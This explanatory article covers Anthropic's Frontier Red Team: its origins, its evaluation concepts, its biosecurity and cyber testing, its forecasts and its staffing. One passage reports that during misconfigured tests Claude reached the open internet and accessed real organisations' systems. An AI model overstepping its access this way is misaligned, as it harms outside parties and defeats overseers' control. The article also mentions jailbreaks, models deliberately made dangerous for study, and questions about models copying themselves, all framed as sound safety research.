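# Anthropic's Frontier Red Team: origin, mandate and staffing

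## What is the Frontier Red Team?

The Frontier Red Team is a group of researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They test how dangerous the company's most capable models could be, mainly in areas related to national security, and report what they find. "Frontier" is the industry's term for the most capable models at any given time.

The Frontier Red Team, which Logan Graham leads, dates from 2022 and is part of Anthropic, a company that former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded in 2021. Anthropic's main product is Claude, a family of large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, meaning that its charter names a public purpose besides profit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier,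 Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and on how they test them. The Frontier Red Team does part of that testing.

Anthropic describes the team's current mission on its webpage as speeding up coordination on AI safety by "producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defenses against them". The evidence is mostly test results. During 2025, for example, the team entered Claude in hacking competitions designed for people. Anthropic reported on the team's blog that Claude often placed in the top quarter but trailed the best human teams on the hardest problems. To improve defences, the team has announced a scanner that maintainers of open-source software can use to look for security holes in their code. The team also describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of more than 100 open-source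 libraries within a few weeks.

### Red teaming, and whom it protects

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. A bank's red team might send staff fake emails and try to get into the payment system, then report any ways in that it found. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) uses the term to mean adversarial testing and applies it to a new target, the knowledge and skill inside a language model.

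According to Graham, a traditional security red team protects an organisation from outside attackers by finding weaknesses in its systems, while his team aims to protect society from Anthropic's own models by discovering what they can do before those abilities become dangerous (Goldman, 2025, *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, *Fortune*). The team's members ask what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm, and what models will be able to do next year that they can't do now.

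This difference affects how the company responds to a discovery. A bank can change a forgotten password on its server, but Claude's skill at finding software flaws isn't a mistake to correct. Customers pay for it, and defenders need it as much as attackers do. Goldman relays Anthropic's comparison with nuclear science, where the knowledge behind power plants can also inform weapons. When the team finds a dangerous ability, the company usually has to decide what protections to put around it, because removing it would often remove something useful too.

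Anthropic also needs ordinary security red teaming. In plans from October 2024 that are still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) said it would work with outside specialists who simulate attacks on the company, including attacks by insiders. Among other things, these specialists help protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### The basic terms

An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test that scores what a model can do or how it behaves. A common kind in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a tester hides a secret code in a deliberately vulnerable computer system and the model shows that it broke in by producing the code. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported that on Cybench, a public set of such exercises, the newest Claude model solved about a third of the problems within five attempts, compared with about 5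 percent for the company's best model a year earlier. Those scores are long out of date, but they show why repeating a test is useful. An expert who chats with a model for a week may understand its abilities better than a test would show, but that impression is hard to compare with one formed a year earlier.

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with ordinary resources such as a search engine. Because it is a difference between two groups, a high score from one group doesn't establish it. A model that gives the chemical formula of a well-known poison provides almost no uplift, since anyone can look it up. In the team's small experiments, described in the same 2025 post, volunteers worked on paper through a scenario about acquiring and planning to use a biological weapon. Those with a recent Claude model seemed to do better than those with only the internet,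 but even the best plan made with Claude contained mistakes that would have made it fail in reality.

The size of any uplift also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use, which varies by company. For one of its thresholds on biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For its threshold on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing a date is useful because if the comparison group could use last month's models, measured uplift might stay small each year while the absolute danger grew.

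CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Specialists group the four because each can kill on a scale that conventional weapons rarely reach, but testing for them differs a good deal. The difference is clearest for nuclear weapons, where the information is so sensitive that the US National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, ran its own tests of Claude in a classified setting.

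A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protections. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company safety policies that existed in December 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets one for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. This threshold describes uplift in words and gives no score. Nobody can test it directly, so the company has to argue from substitutes such as written plans and laboratory-knowledge tests. Anthropic concedes that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

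The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contains these thresholds and links them to protections. Anthropic first published it in September 2023 and calls it voluntary. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version in early December. For models with the ability described in the science graduate example, the policy commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving a particular set of protections, whatever its competitors do. The policy also includes a more demanding standard, which Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to meet unconditionally on its own.

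That split dates from a rewrite of the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund list the loss of that commitment among their main concerns, though they came to view the rewrite more favourably overall. They also noticed that it removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, without giving a reason. The policy's weapons thresholds therefore now cover only the chemical and biological parts of the "CBRN" mentioned in older material about the team. The removal of cyber operations is odder, given how much of the team's recent work is on hacking.

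AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, are the RSP's grades of protection. At ASL-2, the baseline for Anthropic's models until May 2025, the company trained them to refuse dangerous CBRN requests and defended their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds further measures, including classifiers and security meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. The classifiers are separate models that check prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under ASL-3.

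Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed them, but could no longer be confident that it fell short of the threshold. People often misread an ASL as a verdict on the model. Goldman, for instance, wrote that the ASL-3 designation meant Opus 4 significantly enhanced a user's ability to obtain such weapons. Anthropic is partly responsible for the confusion, because until October 2024 it used the term for models as well as protections. It now uses ASLs only for protections already in place, and describes what future models will need in terms of the argument a developer should be able to make for their safety.

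### Three questions that are easy to confuse

News about "Claude and bioweapons" or "Claude and hackers" may be about what a model can do, whether its safeguards work, or who is misusing it now. Evidence that answers one of these questions is often poor evidence for another.

The Frontier Red Team's main job is to find out what a model can do, and its testers generally want the model's safeguards removed for this work. In the biology project that Anthropic described in 2023, experts spent more than 150 hours with a model through a special interface that lacked the monitoring and enforcement tools on the public version. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls it standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards used on released models. One reason is that when a model refuses a request, testers learn very little about what it knows.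 Another is that someone who stole the weights could use the model without those safeguards. But testing this way also carries a risk. In four of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration left Claude connected to the open internet, and it gained access to the systems of real organisations.

To test whether Claude's protections hold, testers use the version customers get and look for a jailbreak, a way of wording or disguising requests so that the model or its classifiers let something dangerous through. Anthropic pays outsiders for jailbreaks through a bug bounty programme. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met a goal of matching the programme's hundreds of participants with its own automated system, judged on classifiers that guard against biological weapons. Anthropic calls this work "red-teaming" too, so people may wrongly credit or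 blame the Frontier Red Team for all of it. A separate Safeguards team has the main responsibility for protections on released models.

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates who is misusing Claude now, starting from actual accounts and what people did with them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from cyberattack and fraud to biological misuse. Only one case involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos class. It was a case of illicit distillation, the unauthorised use of a model's answers to train another model. This is reassuring, but it is little evidence of what those models could do for a determined attacker. The low number of cases may reflect good safeguards, limited access or the short time the models had been available.

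In May 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for extra protections, but added them anyway. It did not need evidence that anyone had built a weapon with the model. The teams' work overlaps somewhat. The 2023 biology project was meant to measure danger, but its researchers also found that changes to training reduced harmful answers and that filters made dangerous information harder to extract. The Frontier Red Team's mission includes prototyping defences, which leaves room for such work.

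### How much of this is Anthropic's own account

Most of the public record on the team comes from Anthropic, its employer. Anthropic wrote the mission statement and the policy, ran or commissioned most of the tests, and decides which results to release. In the 2023 biology project, it published general conclusions but withheld the details as too sensitive. That is defensible for that subject, but it means outsiders can't check the findings.

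Graham's leadership of the team has firmer support. A House Committee on Homeland Security hearing record lists Graham as "Department Head, Frontier Red Team", and *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026), a Fox Business article, also names Graham as the team's leader. Goldman's reporting is independent and includes critics of the company, though its description of the team's purpose relies largely on interviews with Graham and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have also tested Claude models before release, so Anthropic's assessments are not the only ones.

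Williams and Freund judged in March 2026 that Anthropic's new transparency measures "still largely rely on self-reporting". The main measure is a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. The latest is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August. Anthropic has given up a little control over the process since March. From April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could request outside review of these reports and had to approve the reviewers. Since July the company has also had to disclose, at least in general terms, when it has redacted the public version.

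## When and why was it set up?

Logan Graham has headed the Frontier Red Team since November 2022, according to the CV he filed with Congress. Goldman reports that he helped found it that year. Graham, who had spent the previous two years advising the British prime minister, pitched the idea to Anthropic.

Anthropic's writing from 2023 suggests a slower start. In a post on July 26, 2023, an early public account of the work, Anthropic said it was "building up our frontier threats red teaming research team" and invited people to apply. Some months later, it still described the team as new when it answered questions from the British government. One answer, *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, says that a former UK official on Anthropic's staff "is launching a new research team". Another, *Red teaming and model evaluations*, mentions a post from October 2023, so the answers date from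 that month or later.

These dates are compatible. People often put their latest job title on a CV for their whole time at a company, and Graham most likely began the work in November 2022, mostly with outside experts, and hired colleagues later. This fits the account of one contractor, the biosecurity research firm Gryphon Scientific, which started working with AI developers in February 2023 after Anthropic approached it. So 2022 is a fair founding date for the project, but there was probably not much of a team until the second half of 2023.

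Anthropic set up the team to test for dangers that take specialist knowledge to recognise. It had already done red teaming with crowdworkers, people it paid through online platforms to try to draw harmful answers out of its models. Crowdworkers can recognise an insult or a racist joke, but very few could tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. In the July post, Anthropic noted that researchers had been warning for some time that models might gain abilities that matter to national security, and argued that testing for these takes specialists and a lot of their time.

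The chief executive gave a broader reason that same week. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) asked why Anthropic builds a technology it considers so dangerous, and answered in part that a company at the frontier can "see ahead and warn about risks". The team's job is to find those risks, so its work also supports Anthropic's case for building powerful models at all.

### The biology pilot

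Anthropic tried out its method on biology. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over about six months testing how much the company's model could help someone design or acquire a biological weapon. They used a secure interface without the public version's monitoring, and Anthropic taught them how to jailbreak the model.

The work began with a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm, how they would do it and what they would need to know. The experts and Anthropic's staff asked which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate it would have to be. According to the case study that Anthropic contributed to Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), they also identified the barriers that currently stop people from doing harm, and chose tasks that would show whether a model could get someone past them. (The Forum is an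 industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023.)

One alarming answer matters little under this approach, because an attacker needs many correct answers in a row. If a model gives the right advice on each step of a ten-step project 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all ten steps right only about 35 percent of the time.

The next step was to probe the model. Anthropic's rule of thumb was that specialists in the subject and specialists in language models should together spend at least 100 hours with a model. It didn't name its experts, but Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identified Gryphon as the firm it had hired. The fullest description of their work is in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023). Casagrande told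 a Senate forum that his staff wrote several dozen questions about critical gaps in knowledge, covering the whole path to a weapon.

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so Gryphon asked every question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and a few critical ones nearly always.

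"At least sometimes" is a low bar. A model that is right only 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of producing at least one right answer in ten tries, and a novice may not know which of the ten to believe. The questions a model gets right nearly every time are more worrying. It is also unclear how much of this applies to Claude, because Gryphon worked with several developers and Casagrande described the results for frontier models in general.

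Anthropic turned what the experts had learned from the probing into automated evaluations, which it could run on each new model without another 150 hours of their time. This is difficult when the test questions are themselves sensitive. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* acknowledged that red teaming was still "more art than science" and listed some of the difficulties. Certain tests need people with security clearances, who may be unable to tell the developer what they found. And if a model produces legally controlled information, the testers could be in legal trouble.

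The last step was to mitigate the risks. Anthropic adjusted the model's training with Constitutional AI, its method of teaching a model to follow written principles, so that the model could better distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology. It also added classifiers to make it harder to collect the long chain of expert answers that an attacker would need. Both measures were in the public version of Claude by July 2023. Anthropic published no figures for either, so outsiders cannot judge how much they helped.

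### What the pilot found

Anthropic's main finding was that the best models of the time could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert's level. This was uncommon in most of the areas it studied but frequent in others. Its tests also showed signs that larger models were more capable, and it predicted that giving models tools would make them more capable still.

The company concluded from this that a model without safeguards could speed up someone's efforts to misuse biology, compared with having only the internet, and could let them do things they otherwise couldn't. It judged both effects to be "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

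Gryphon had direct evidence of the growth. With the developers' help, it tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year before, using more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times. The earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought the study's timing was unusual. He wrote that a year earlier, his team would probably have concluded that the risk was low because the models didn't understand scientific concepts. A year after the study, models that could truly help an attacker might already be available, he wrote.

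The evidence for the comparison with the internet was much weaker. The pilot had no control group, and the July post lists measuring a model's speedup against a search engine as a "very important" experiment for the future. Casagrande also wrote that the red-team study couldn't show that the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or that a language model was a better source of it than a search engine or even a library. On the point that mattered most for policy, Anthropic was relying on the judgement of experts who had spent many hours with the model, which has some value as evidence but doesn't measure uplift.

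### Washington, July 2023

Anthropic published these findings in a post about the pilot on July 26, five days after it and six other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, they agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks, among others. PBS reported that the administration meant the commitments as an immediate measure ahead of a longer-term push. Amodei testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on July 25, the day before the post came out.

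In the testimony, Amodei told senators that some steps in causing harm with biology require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. He said models at the time could supply part of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". He also said Anthropic had briefed US government officials and researchers at private institutes, whom he didn't name, and that all of them found the results "disquieting".

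He used the pilot to argue for a law requiring new models to pass safety tests during training and before release, with national security risks as the top priority. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology oversee the process, and accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. The team's research was therefore also political evidence from its first public appearance, which is a reason to look closely at the forecast that came with it.

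### The two-to-three-year forecast

Anthropic worried that without safeguards these risks could become real "in the next two to three years, rather than five or more". Counting from the post, that means between July 2025 and July 2026. Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that by then AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing pieces, unless developers put appropriate protections in place.

Amodei called this "a straightforward extrapolation". He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates imply that effective computing power was growing roughly six- to twentyfold a year. They don't measure how much of that growth would turn into help with a weapon. For that, he relied on the pilot and on models'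 general record of quickly learning to do things that had recently seemed impossible.

The sceptics criticised that step. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former scientists from the Soviet and American biological weapons programmes, told Semafor that people tend to assume that new technologies will progress smoothly, and forget the difficulties their users face. In her research, each stage of making a weapon needed different, highly trained specialists. Much of their knowledge is tacit, learned through hands-on laboratory work and hard to write down. This matters more in biology than in most fields because living material is fragile. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security added that even after years of intense study, virologists can't reliably predict how a new strain of the COVID-19 virus will affect people.

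*Semafor*'s reporter thought there wasn't yet enough evidence that language models increased the risk, especially compared with a search engine, and noticed that AI researchers writing about the danger rarely mentioned these objections. Casagrande replied that the models were developing extremely fast and were already much better at science than he had expected. That is a good answer to the objection that the models know too little, but it does little to rebut Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, which would hold even if every answer the models gave were correct. Anthropic declined to comment further on its findings.

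### How the forecast has held up

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that AI models were mostly below expert level on public multiple-choice tests of knowledge about risky biology in early 2023, then rapidly approached perfect scores on most of them. One exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio designed to test the practical troubleshooting that virologists learn in the lab. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that Claude had gone from below the level of leading virologists on this test to comfortably above it within a year. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of the expert virologists who took the test.

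Those scores also bear on the argument about tacit knowledge. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to Transformer that people may call some knowledge tacit only because it takes years of experience to hold so many scattered facts in mind. A model can hold them without that experience. If he is right, part of the barrier that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described is information after all, though manual skill with a pipette presumably isn't.

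Planning experiments showed the same trend, though the early results were weak. RAND, a US research organisation, ran one with models from the summer of 2023 (RAND 2024). Teams playing attackers planned a biological attack on paper, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts scored the plans, and RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. However, Casagrande, whose firm worked on the study, had told senators in December 2023 that teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan, but not on the science. He called that finding preliminary because there were so few teams. He also wondered whether participants with little experience of language models had used them badly.

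By 2025 Anthropic was getting a clearer result. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had a Claude 4 model without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic ran these trials itself and acknowledges that written plans are imperfect proxies for carrying them out.

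Laboratory experiments test the sceptics' objection most directly, and they give the forecast the least support. In 2024 Anthropic ran one in which eight people carried out basic procedures, and it saw no uplift from Claude. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, which the company took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many believe. The experiment was too small and its tasks too simple to settle that question.

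In a much larger trial released in early 2026, the nonprofit Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt five laboratory tasks with either the internet or a leading model from mid-2025, Transformer reports. Between 5 and 7 percent of each group completed the three core tasks, and the models didn't significantly help. Participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource.

This is the best evidence against the forecast, with two qualifications. If the groups were about equal in size, only four or five people in each finished the core tasks, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on that measure. The trial also used models from the very start of the period Anthropic had named, and those available by the end were considerably stronger.

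Anthropic's own decisions matched the forecast fairly closely. It adopted ASL-3 protections as a precaution in May 2025, 22 months after the post. When the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, according to Transformer, it justified the same protections by "the model's demonstrated capabilities". It also admitted it wasn't sure how uplift in an evaluation translates to the real world.

Nobody had carried out a biological attack with AI's help when Transformer's article appeared. This doesn't prove the warnings wrong, because the forecast was about models without safeguards, and biological attacks were so rare before AI that a few years without one would be likely anyway. The cases of suspected misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026 are also hard to interpret. Five involved biology, and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological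 weapons* describes these as research that could aid weapons development, but such work can also have a peaceful purpose.

Anthropic was right that models would soon have expert knowledge, and roughly right about when it would stop being able to dismiss the danger. Amodei warned that a model could take a novice all the way to a working weapon. That remains unproven, and the largest laboratory trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 could not do it.

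### What became of the promises

In the July post, Anthropic also promised to set up a disclosure process for AI companies and others to report national security risks, and ways to reduce them, to those who needed to know. It said it was already piloting one. Security researchers have long used a similar process for software flaws, in which the finder tells the maker privately before telling the public. A dangerous ability in a language model is harder to report because several companies' models may have it.

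Progress was slow. In October 2023 Anthropic said it was still establishing the process, and it asked policymakers for legal protection that could include a "responsible disclosure protocol". Companies did not reach an agreement until March 2025, twenty months after the post. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from the Frontier Model Forum, says that all the Forum's member firms had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the scope and the legal protections.

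In 2023, Anthropic had wanted to include "other stakeholders" and select government agencies, but the agreement is open only to members of the Forum. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols, but gave no numbers. It still listed a trial with companies outside the Forum as a future step, and said channels to governments would be built "as needed". Anthropic does brief governments directly, but it chooses what to tell them.

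The post also recommended that impartial new organisations carry out national security evaluations, acting as intermediaries between companies and governments, and Anthropic offered to support groups that took this up. It already knew that outside testing was difficult. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had checked Anthropic's models for abilities such as copying themselves or gathering resources, and the work took far more of Anthropic's engineers' time than expected. The Center had kept its methods private to protect the integrity of the test. When Anthropic read the final report, it realised that it could have helped the auditors draw out more of the model's abilities if it had known what they were doing.

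Governments later provided the closest match to what the post described. The US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They later tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic says it used their analysis when deciding what level of protection that model needed. The institutes work under voluntary agreements, so their access depends on the company's consent.

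Private evaluators have also grown. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025, and describes the field as moving from one-off projects towards "something closer to an ecosystem". Outsiders now examine some of Anthropic's reasoning as well as its models. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems automating research and development. Because METR expected Anthropic to amend the report, it published two versions of its review and advised readers to rely on the one that judged the report as first received.

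## Who leads it and who works on it?

Logan Graham, who has led the team from the start, came to AI through economics. According to the CV he filed with Congress, he earned an economics degree at the University of British Columbia, went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship and finished a doctorate in machine learning in 2020. His thesis was about causality and interpretability, the study of how a machine-learning system reaches its outputs. As a student he also worked at X, Google's research lab, where he was the first hire on a project combining machine learning with biology. That work involved genomics and agriculture, and the CV lists no laboratory experience with dangerous pathogens.

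From July 2020 to July 2022, Graham was a special adviser to Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister. He was the lead adviser on AI, and he writes that he "conceived of and wrote" Britain's National AI Strategy. He also says he oversaw the government's biosecurity and defence AI strategies. He may overstate his role, since many people usually contribute to government strategies. Still, few machine-learning researchers have spent two years working that closely with ministers, and his job at Anthropic involves a lot of contact with governments.

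In June 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, relayed an Axios report that Graham and two colleagues were meeting the US Commerce Department. The government and Anthropic were then in a dispute over export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models.

### Why a tester might make models more capable

According to his CV, Graham is responsible for "evaluating and enhancing advanced capabilities of AI models". There are good reasons for a safety tester's job description to include "enhancing", even if the word is surprising in that context.

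A model's score depends on the equipment around it. If a model fails a hacking exercise because it has no convenient way to run the programs it needs, the testers have learned only that it lacks a tool, which a real attacker could add. Anthropic reported on the team's blog that language models with no special training in cybersecurity could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers once researchers gave them a new toolkit. Without the toolkit, testers would have underestimated the danger.

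In the recruiting post *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, team member Heaton (2025) lists building software "to squeeze the best possible performance from models" among the duties of the people who run evaluations.

Enhancing a model can also give an early indication of what the next one could do. In an advertisement for a biosecurity researcher, Anthropic suggested that the new hire might fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) to see whether it became superhuman on a test. If a little extra training produces a dangerous ability, a later model may well have that ability from the start. More recently the team has had a third reason to enhance models, because software for defending networks also needs a capable model.

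The difficulty is that a technique that gets more out of Claude in a test could also make Claude a better product. Anthropic's Horizons team, which leads its research on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), has contributed to all Claude models. Anthropic said in a job advertisement for Horizons that the team collaborates closely with the red team. Testers need that contact for their warnings to reach the people who train the models. But the contact also means their methods could end up in commercial systems, and it isn't clear from the public record whether any have.

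### How many people

The team had 11 members in December 2024, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article summarised in the AI newsletter Ben's Bites. Goldman put the number at about 15 in September 2025. Graham's CV also gives 15 researchers, plus "dozens of external contractors", but doesn't specify how many contractors worked at the same time or for how long.

In March 2026 Anthropic combined the Frontier Red Team with two groups that study AI's effects on society and the economy to form the Anthropic Institute, a research unit led by co-founder Jack Clark. The whole institute had about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. If the red team still had 15 members and all of them moved over, it would have made up about half of the institute. No 2026 figure for the team alone appears to be public. In job advertisements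 that year, Anthropic still called the team "small, focused".

The company was growing much faster. In the week of Goldman's article, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion and that its annualized revenue had passed $5 billion. A job site that carried Anthropic's *Research Engineer* advertisement for the team in 2025 listed the company as having 1,001 to 5,000 employees. By that estimate, the team made up 0.3 to 1.5 percent of the staff.

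That share understates how much Anthropic spends on safety, because other groups work on safeguards and on the models' behaviour. The absolute number is more of a concern. According to Heaton, in early 2025 the team had small sub-teams for autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity, and was hiring people to run the evaluations that the Responsible Scaling Policy requires. Fifteen people divided evenly among those four jobs would be about four each, so one resignation could remove much of the company's in-house expertise on a subject.

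### Who they are

Public sources confirm the roles of only a few members. The clearest case is Newton Cheng. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he is "Frontier Red Team, Cyber Lead" and leads the team's work on cyber misuse. His interests include threat modelling and making tests of hacking ability more realistic. The profile is undated, so he may have changed roles since.

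Keane Lucas also works on cybersecurity. He is a former US Air Force captain. According to his entry in InfoconDB, a database of security conferences, he served as a cyberspace operations officer. He then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he applied machine learning to malware detection. In August 2025 he gave the team's first talk at DEF CON, the world's largest hacker convention. He described Claude's successes in hacking contests and its odder failures, such as making up the secret codes it was supposed to steal.

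The leads for biology and autonomy are harder to identify. Heaton mentions "internal domain leads" and Goldman reports that the team includes a bioengineering expert and three physicists, but neither gives names. In June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy described the team's experiments with Claude and a robot dog in *Project Fetch*. Their authorship doesn't establish that any of them leads autonomy research, and the team's blog sometimes publishes work by people outside the team. Daniel Freeman may be one of the physicists. His directory profile on The Org (*Daniel Freeman*), a fairly weak source, lists a physics doctorate from Berkeley and several years at Google before he joined Anthropic in November 2023.

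Nicholas Carlini's byline on *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, a February 2026 post on Anthropic's website, places him on the Safeguards team, not the Frontier Red Team. The two are easy to confuse in his case because he is a well-known security researcher and was named with Graham in the report of the Commerce Department meeting. Dave Orr, the other colleague named in that report, is the head of Safeguards.

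### Whom Anthropic has tried to hire

Anthropic's job advertisements for the team changed noticeably between 2025 and 2026, though they show what the company was looking for and may not reflect whom it hired.

In January 2025, Anthropic was looking for people who could measure risks. *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)* (2025) called for an advanced degree in biology or significant professional experience in biological research, along with the ability to write clean code. Anthropic expected "an unusual combination of backgrounds", and its examples of suitable candidates included biologists worried about AI and people who had managed large benchmark projects or written software for astronauts. It wanted someone to start by May if possible.

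The other openings were similar. The main duty of Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* was to design tests of what models can do on their own, run them regularly and forecast the results. The *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team* posting listed experience with evaluations and with distributed systems, in which many computers share a task. Heaton thought the engineering job was ideal for generalists. He wrote that they would spend half their time building reliable systems and half thinking seriously about questions such as how an AI model might set up a computer cluster and copy itself onto it.

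By 2026 Anthropic also wanted people who could build defences. The first duty in its job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* is to develop systems for tasks such as finding and fixing software flaws, detecting malware and strengthening networks, and the second is testing. Candidates need deep expertise in security. In one sample project, AI defenders compete against AI attackers.

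Anthropic advertised for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* to build "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately make dangerous in some respect so that they can study them, and then to build other AI agents that detect and disrupt these systems. Experience with reinforcement learning or robotics was an advantage. Anthropic also advertised for a senior engineer or scientist to lead hardware research and for a scientist to study societal risks from advanced models.

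These 2026 advertisements don't mention biologists. Anthropic's biosecurity listing came down from one job site on August 4, 2025, perhaps only because the company had filled the post. But Anthropic's 2026 listing *Research Manager, Biological Safety* was for a job in Safeguards, managing a group that tests models' biological abilities. Anthropic therefore seems to be doing at least part of its hiring for biology tests outside the Frontier Red Team. The team may still employ biologists, since they could be very useful to its work on national security.

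In February 2025 most of the team worked on the US West Coast, with some people on the East Coast and a couple in London, and Anthropic was advertising jobs in London and Seattle. In its 2026 advertisements for cyber and autonomy jobs, Anthropic required every new hire to move to San Francisco before starting. The advertised salaries went up to $850,000, twice the 2025 maximum of $425,000 for a biosecurity engineer. The newer range may cover more senior people, because Anthropic expected some candidates for the cyber job to set research strategy.

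### Craftiness and belief in rapid progress

Graham told Goldman that he most wants "craftiness", rather than any particular background. This makes sense for a tester, because a model that fails a task when asked directly may succeed when someone breaks the task into pieces or supplies a missing tool, and a determined attacker would try all of that. Dan Lahav, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, said the members also have to communicate clearly, and described them as "philosophers blended with AI scientists". His company had tested Claude 4, so he knows the work but isn't disinterested.

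Graham also called himself "AGI-pilled", which he defined as believing that models will just keep getting better. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the idea of an AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. He said the team's views are diverse, but those who choose to join are probably "on average, more AGI-pilled than most".

This belief is an advantage because a tester who expects a model to succeed will keep trying after it fails, and giving up too early is the more dangerous mistake in this job. Yann LeCun, then a chief scientist at Meta, argued in 2025 that current models were "dumber than a cat". A team that agreed with him would have had little reason to spend weeks building tools for a model. The belief has also fit the scores so far, which rose quickly in both biology and hacking.

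But someone who is right that models will improve can still be wrong about how dangerous they are. A high score on a virology test fits their expectations, so they may not question carefully enough whether a novice could use the answers. They may also choose tests that make progress easy to see. If most of a 15-person team shares the same expectation, there may be nobody to object.

The same expectation influences what Anthropic tells governments. Clark told Goldman that the company's forecast to the White House of "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027" came directly from the kinds of tests the team runs. He trusted the scores because the tests had never been published, so no model could have learned the answers from the internet. Keeping the tests private is a sound precaution, but it also prevents sceptics from checking whether they measure what the team thinks they do.

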